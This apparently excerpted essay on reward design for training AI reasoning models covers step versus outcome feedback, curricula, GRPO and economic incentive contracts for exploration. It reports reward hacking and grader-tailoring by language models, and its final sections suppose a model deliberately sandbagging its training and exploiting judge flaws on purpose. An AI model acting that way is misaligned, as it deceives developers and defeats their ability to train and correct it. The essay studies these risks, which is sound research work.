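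A robot that could plan a hundred moves ahead would not need the extra points, and they would make it perform worse. It could go back and forth to collect them instead of finishing, like the bicycle rider rewarded for moving toward its goal. A reward that corrects for a learner's limits can therefore lead to reward hacking once those limits disappear.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed rewards can make up for an agent's limits. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), they went on to adjust the reward while the agent was learning, using its experience so far, which suits a learner whose limits change.

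Automatic searches can also find rewards that make a model worse. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three of 50 rewards found by a search left a language model much worse at math than its basic rewards did. One subtracted a point if the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning, which was meant to stop the model from copying the answer there. The model learned to leave the right number out of its reasoning and then guess. With another, the model wrote almost no reasoning before giving an arbitrary number, and only 3% of its answers were right. The search could discard these rewards because it compared the trained models by their answers, but a developer who judged the models by the rewards they were trained on would not have noticed the problem.

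### Changing the mixture during training

As the system improves, it moves down the table of success rates and has less to learn from step scores. This suggests starting with feedback on the steps and shifting toward feedback on outcomes.

The most common version is to imitate worked solutions first and use reinforcement learning afterward. Uesato and colleagues got slightly fewer wrong answers this way than by training on ORM scores without the human solutions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give a theoretical reason for combining the two. In their model, some imitation reduces the number of step checks needed later, because the system no longer has to try all *k* options for each token. The step checks reduce the number of worked solutions needed at the start. However, imitation with a better-chosen learning rate did as well as the combination with the same number of worked solutions. DeepSeek's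 R1-Zero learned to reason without an imitation stage, but it started from a strong base model that could already solve some of its problems.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) also gives the system part of a worked solution, rewards it for completing the rest, and withdraws the help gradually, at a pace set separately for each problem. The system therefore never has to face a task that it would complete only once in a thousand attempts. In the ten-step example, revealing the first seven steps raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 8. Once the system gets each of the last three steps right 95% of the time, the developer can reveal only six, and the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95³, or 43%.

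*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses brief guidance from a teacher model on a few problems at the edge of the system's ability, then returns to outcome training. The researchers measured how many problems the system could solve at least once in 256 attempts, which shows whether it has learned something new or only become more consistent. This number rose more reliably than with outcome training alone. The results of both methods suggest that a system can move beyond its base model's abilities when it gets some outside help with the steps.

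Direct evidence on lowering λ during training is scarce. Palandye and colleagues held it fixed throughout each run. Two earlier results suggest that step scores can be useful early and harmful later. Tan and colleagues trained a model only on grades for its reasoning, and Cheng and colleagues trained one on its lowest step score. Both models did well at first, then learned to exploit their scores. Reducing λ before then might have kept the early gains, although neither team tested this.

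Standard GRPO would interfere with a schedule that gradually lowers λ, because λ cancels when every answer in a group is wrong, so lowering it has no effect on those groups. A small fixed λ already works as a rough schedule. In groups of eight answers with a 50% chance of getting each step right, 99% of groups have no right answer, so step scores control nearly all the training. When the chance per step is 90%, most groups are mixed, and step scores have only the small influence the developer intended. But at 99%, about 45% of groups contain only right answers, and step scores again control the training in those groups.

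VeriGate uses step scores only for problems where every attempt fails. The system therefore stops receiving them for a problem once it starts solving that problem, but still receives them for harder ones. This schedule is cleaner than lowering a single λ over time, which would phase out step scores for easier and harder problems together.

Whether process feedback should fade at all depends on why the developer uses it. If the developer uses it only to teach the system to reach right answers, it becomes unnecessary once the system can reach them. If the developer also wants sound reasoning or safe actions for their own sake, removing the step scores removes the reward for them, and a system that already gets most answers right may then drift back toward solutions like B.

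### Paying people to explore

Some economic models also include agents who don't know which method is best. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) finds that the best way to motivate innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward long-run success, neither of which ordinary pay for performance does.

Suppose an agent works for two periods. A familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of always failing. An agent that explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and switches to the familiar one if it doesn't. This gives 1.1 successes on average, compared with 1 for an agent that never explores.

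| Results in the two periods | Chance if the agent explores | Chance if the agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 40% | 25% |
| Success, failure | 0% | 25% |
| Failure, success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, failure | 30% | 25% |

If exploring costs the agent more than a tenth of the bonus for one success, the agent won't explore for a simple bonus on each success. The principal has to pay for patterns of results that suggest exploration. A success followed by a failure can come only from the familiar method, so it should earn nothing extra. A failure followed by a success is more likely if the agent explored, and so are two failures.

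Manso's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), reports the same ordering. Under the best contract for exploration, an early failure followed by a success earns more than a success followed by a failure. Even two failures may earn more than a success followed by a failure, but not always, because an agent who does no work would also fail twice.

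Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this in a laboratory. One group of participants received a fixed wage, another a share of all their profits, and a third a share of only their profits from the second half of the experiment. The third group explored more and performed better than the others.

GRPO does not protect early failures in this way. Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a problem. Seven use a familiar approach, and four of those succeed. The eighth tries a new approach and fails. The new approach gets an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely, even if it would have worked well with practice. The narrowing that Wang and colleagues observed is an extreme version of this. A judge who gave partial credit for a promising start could reduce the penalty.

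The participants in the experiment explored because they knew that only later profits would count. Copying their contract would do less for a system that doesn't anticipate future rewards. Delaying outcome scoring would keep its early failures from being penalized, but it wouldn't give the system a reason to explore.

Manso also finds that timely feedback on performance is essential. An employer can tell an employee how a first attempt went without changing their pay, so information and incentives can be separate. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to provide both. A developer who wants to tell the system that a step was wrong normally has to make that step less likely. Imitation and revealed solutions provide information without scoring the system's own steps.

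### When the system knows what earns the reward

Manso's agent needs a reason to explore because it can foresee what its choices will earn. A system that understands how it is being trained may have some of the same foresight, in which case the contract models fit it better. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly adjusted their behavior to match what they believed a grader rewarded. Such a system can infer that a certain way of writing loops is preferred and use it on the first attempt, without first having to discover it by accident.

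When a system can already work out how to earn the reward, there is less reason to use step scores to teach it, and distorted measures become more dangerous. A weak system discovers a flaw in its judge only by exploiting it by chance and being rewarded. If exploiting the flaw takes ten steps, and the system has an even chance of taking each one, this would happen about once in 1,024 attempts. A system that can work out what the judge will overlook could take all ten steps deliberately.

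Such a system could also resist acquiring an ability by not trying properly, because outcome training strengthens only behavior that the system produces. If it reduced its chance of getting each of ten steps right from 95% to 50%, its success rate would fall from 60% to 0.1%, and most groups of attempts would contain no success to reinforce. To the developer, the task would look like an ordinary hard problem. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether models do this.

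A system in training can't refuse its reward, but one that understood its training well enough could make the reward ineffective by never doing what would earn it. Feedback on the steps would be harder to avoid in this way, because a judge can still reward an attempt that gets five steps out of ten right. Imitation doesn't rely on the system's own attempts at all.
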